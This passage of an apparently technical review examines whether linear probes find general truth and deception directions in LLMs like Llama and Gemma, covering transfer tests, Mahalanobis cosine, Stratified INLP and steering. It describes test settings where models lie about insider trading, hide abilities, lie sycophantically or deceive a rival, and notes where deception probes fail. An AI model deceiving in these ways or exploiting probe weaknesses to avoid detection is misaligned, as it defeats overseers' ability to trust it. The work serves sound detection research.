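They also used three existing tests in which models lie about insider trading, hide their abilities or play a deceptive role. For each domain, they trained a logistic-regression probe on one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model. The table shows some of the results.

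| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any domain | New examples from the same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five kinds of truth | The two kinds of lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

A single probe trained on all domains did about as well in each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist, and that training on one domain often fails to find them.

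The reversed labels in the expectation-inverted data complicate this conclusion. A direction that tracked literal truth in the same way everywhere would score 0 on those data, not 1. Adding a signal for the "be dishonest" prompt would not change how the statements are ranked, because every statement in the dataset has that prompt. The joint probe must use something else. It could be a feature for whether a statement meets the user's expectations, which would be a general direction for honesty rather than truth. It could also be a combination of several truth features, each active in only some contexts.

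### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compare their weight vectors. Let w_1 and w_2 be the weights of two probes and Σ the covariance matrix of the test data. Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

w_1^T Σ w_2 / √((w_1^T Σ w_1)(w_2^T Σ w_2)).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If Σ is the identity, it reduces to the ordinary cosine.

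The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose the data have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The ordinary cosine is −0.92, so the probes look almost opposite. But the second coordinate hardly varies, so the two probes' scores are nearly identical, and the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.995.

Ying and colleagues compared the probes trained on each pair of domains. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, including some that transferred almost perfectly. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 200, so differences between probes along the remaining dimensions distort the ordinary cosine without affecting predictions. A near-zero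 ordinary cosine between two truth directions is therefore poor evidence that the domains share nothing.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains why the relation between AUROC and Mahalanobis cosine is nearly linear. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If scores are normally distributed and the classes are equally common, AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the best probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine with that probe is about s/√(4 + s²). Both curves flatten as s grows, so AUROC is nearly a linear function of the cosine.

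| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In tests on three models, several layers and two other subjects (gender classification and general language tasks), R² was always above 0.93, while for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06. R² fell to 0.79 when the reference probe was the difference between class means.

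The measure explains transfer but can't be used to predict it for an unlabelled domain, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled data from that domain. Anyone with those labels could test the original probe directly.

### Stratified INLP

Ying and colleagues separate general from specific directions with Stratified INLP, which builds on iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction.

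1. Fit a probe to all the domains together, and scale its weights to a vector v of length 1.
2. Remove that direction by replacing each feature vector x with x − v(v^T x).
3. Repeat both steps to obtain several general directions at right angles to one another.
4. Do the same for groups of similar domains, to remove what only those groups share.
5. Fit a separate series of probes to each domain, using only what remains.

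The first general direction had an accuracy between 85% on logical statements and 100% on insider trading, and the next four also did well in every domain. After step 4, most of the domain-specific directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. (The paper's main text lists 14 shared directions removed before step 5, but its appendix lists 22.)

In this procedure, "general" means accurate in every training domain, which is weaker than invariant. In the three-coordinate example, the joint probe for domains A and B is the discriminant from earlier, which lies along (1, 1.2, 0). Stratified INLP would classify it as general because it is accurate in both domains, although it relies partly on the spurious coordinate and fails in the new domain. The direction (1.2, −1, 0) remains after the procedure removes the first. A probe fitted to it in A is 70% accurate there and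 45% accurate in B, so it would count as specific to A. Both directions mix coordinates 1 and 2, so the procedure has not isolated coordinate 1.

Five accurate directions also don't mean that the model holds five separate truth features. Suppose two coordinates both equal the label plus independent noise, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The best probe has weights (1, 4) and is 98.7% accurate. Removing its direction cancels only part of the signal, so the best remaining probe is still 77% accurate. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not an ideal way to erase a concept, but say they chose it because it yields many accurate, orthogonal directions.

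### Directions shared by only some domains

To find directions of intermediate generality, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase the information that predicts truth in one of the five kinds of statement, then retrained the probes on the other domains. These probes were still almost perfect on their own data, whereas erasing a single direction shared by all the domains would have left every probe at chance. The probes still transferred to some domains but failed on others, and the pattern depended on which domain had been erased.

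This shows that the domains do not all depend on exactly the same direction, but the parts that differ could be small. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte estimate that the best probe separates the classes by at least 20 standard deviations in every task they tested. Even if erasure removed 80% of a separation of 20 standard deviations, the remaining 4 would give an AUROC of 0.998.

Ying and colleagues also fitted a model that divides the representation into subspaces, one for each possible group of domains, and estimates how much of the truth signal each subspace holds. It gave the most weight to groups of three to six domains. The model's assumptions favor this result. Its penalty counts a shared subspace only once, however many domains use it, which favors sharing. It also assumes that erasing one domain removes everything that domain shares with others, so a subspace common to all domains could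 not explain any of the performance that remains after the erasure. The transfer tests are therefore better evidence for partial sharing than the fitted model is.

### What changes after post-training

A chat model starts as a base model trained to predict text, then goes through post-training to follow instructions and converse. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the five kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lying.

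| | Base model | Chat model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The relation between these domains was only moderately stable in the base models, and post-training weakened it further. In two pairs of Qwen models, the similarity between the probes' directions fell in the same way only with stronger regularisation. Still, the Llama results show that further training can undo an invariance even if the data and domains stay the same.

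Post-training changes some truth directions less than this. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained probes for simple factual statements on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to the chat version. On six datasets, their accuracy was within four percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on the chat version. The direction for refusing requests changed much more. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction made it refuse all of 100 harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8.

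Ying and colleagues suggest that the new geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but their evidence is correlational, and other changes could cause the sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and finds that post-training barely changes how the model retrieves answers but amplifies the components that carry a user's stated opinion. This is consistent with the chat model still representing the right answer but giving the user's opinion more influence.

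### Layers, negation and harder tasks

How general a truth direction looks also depends on which layer we measure. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms. Someone who examined only layer 8 would therefore conclude that the truth direction reverses with negation, and would miss the direction at layer 25 that handles both forms.

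Some failures remain in the later layers. A probe trained on claims about how many cities in a list of two are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic also did much worse on problems with two or three steps. Poulis and colleagues attribute this to having to track intermediate results. The harder statements in their data were also longer, so length could explain part of the drop.

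How well a probe transfers also depends on the prompt. Without instructions, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to facts about cities. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, their AUROC on those facts averaged 0.96. So an apparent failure to generalise may be due to the prompt rather than to a difference between the two kinds of statement.

### Do general directions affect what a model does?

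Ying and colleagues tested whether the model uses the general and specific directions by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and measuring how the output changes. They steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

Domain-specific directions raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes raise the odds by about 5% and lower them by about 7%, respectively. Ying and colleagues call the effects modest because they shift the model's confidence but don't reliably reverse its answers.

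The comparison also favored the specific directions, because most of them came from factual data and the test used factual questions. The general direction mixed factual truth with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy was even more harmful than the general one, so a direction's effect may have depended on how closely it matched the test rather than on how general it was.

Cho and colleagues got a larger effect with a direction trained and tested on TruthfulQA. Over the full range of steering strengths, the error rate of Qwen2-7B fell from 61% to 52%, while random directions changed it by less than one point. This again shows a domain-specific direction working in its own domain, but the experiment does not test whether a domain-general one would work less well.

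### One general direction, or several combined?

When a joint probe works everywhere, there are two ways to read the result. The model may have a general truth direction that single-domain probes only partly recover, or the probe may simply add up several specific directions. Sometimes these are two descriptions of the same plane. Suppose the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements are

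t_aff = g + p and t_neg = g − p,

where g is a general truth direction and p depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Then g is half the sum of the two specific directions, and p is half their difference. Whether we call g or the specific directions basic is a choice of basis.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured this case in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A general direction built by adding the two specific directions reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The two specific directions had a cosine of −0.415, so if they have equal length, the general direction is 57° from each.

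The readings predict different results on a domain that the joint probe was not trained on. For example, ten domains could each have their own coordinate, which has mean 4y and unit noise in that domain and is pure unit noise in the other nine. A probe that sums the ten coordinates has an AUROC of 0.96 in each of these domains, but 0.5 in an eleventh domain with its own new coordinate. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on every domain they tested it on, so it could have succeeded even if the domains shared nothing.

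The transfer among the five kinds of truth rules out this extreme case, because otherwise a probe trained on one kind would perform at chance on the others. There is also some evidence from new datasets. Cho and colleagues trained probes first on TruthfulQA alone, then on several datasets together, leaving out the one used for testing. The table shows the average AUROC across SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER.

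| | TruthfulQA only | Joint training, test dataset left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The joint probes did well on datasets they had not seen, which is hard to explain without some shared direction. The GPT-2 models gained little, but they are the smallest models and the only ones without instruction tuning, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. The averages leave out a fifth dataset, HaluEval, on which probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47. All three test datasets concern whether an answer is correct, so moving between them is a much smaller change of domain than moving from factual statements to sycophancy.

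The evidence for a single direction is weaker for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested many probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. A standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each dataset, from a set designed for particular types of deception, gave 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues chose these probes using the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit for this set, and a user should expect a lower score. The gap still suggests that different kinds of deception leave different traces in the model's activations.

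Training on both honest and deceptive cases does not guarantee a general direction either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the expected answer is the truth, so a probe trained only on those cases could be tracking either one. A probe trained on both kinds of case had an AUROC of 1.000 on rival cases, while the ally-only probe scored 0.006 on the same activations, which made it look as if the model had hidden the truth. The expected answer behaves like a label-flipping feature here, because it matches the truth with allies and is the opposite with rivals, and a probe can only learn that difference if its training data includes both.

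However, the prompt stated the secret bit, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a second task, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The direction from the first task scored only 0.282 on rival cases, while a newly fitted probe reached 1.000. The bit could be decoded in both tasks, but the direction that looked general in the first did not transfer to the second.

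The results support a direction shared by related kinds of factual statement better than one that also covers sycophancy and deception. A stronger test would train the joint probe on every domain except sycophantic lies, then measure how well it detects them. An AUROC well above the 0.55 of the probes trained on the five kinds of truth would favor a general direction. A score near chance would suggest that the original joint probe needed a direction specific to sycophancy.
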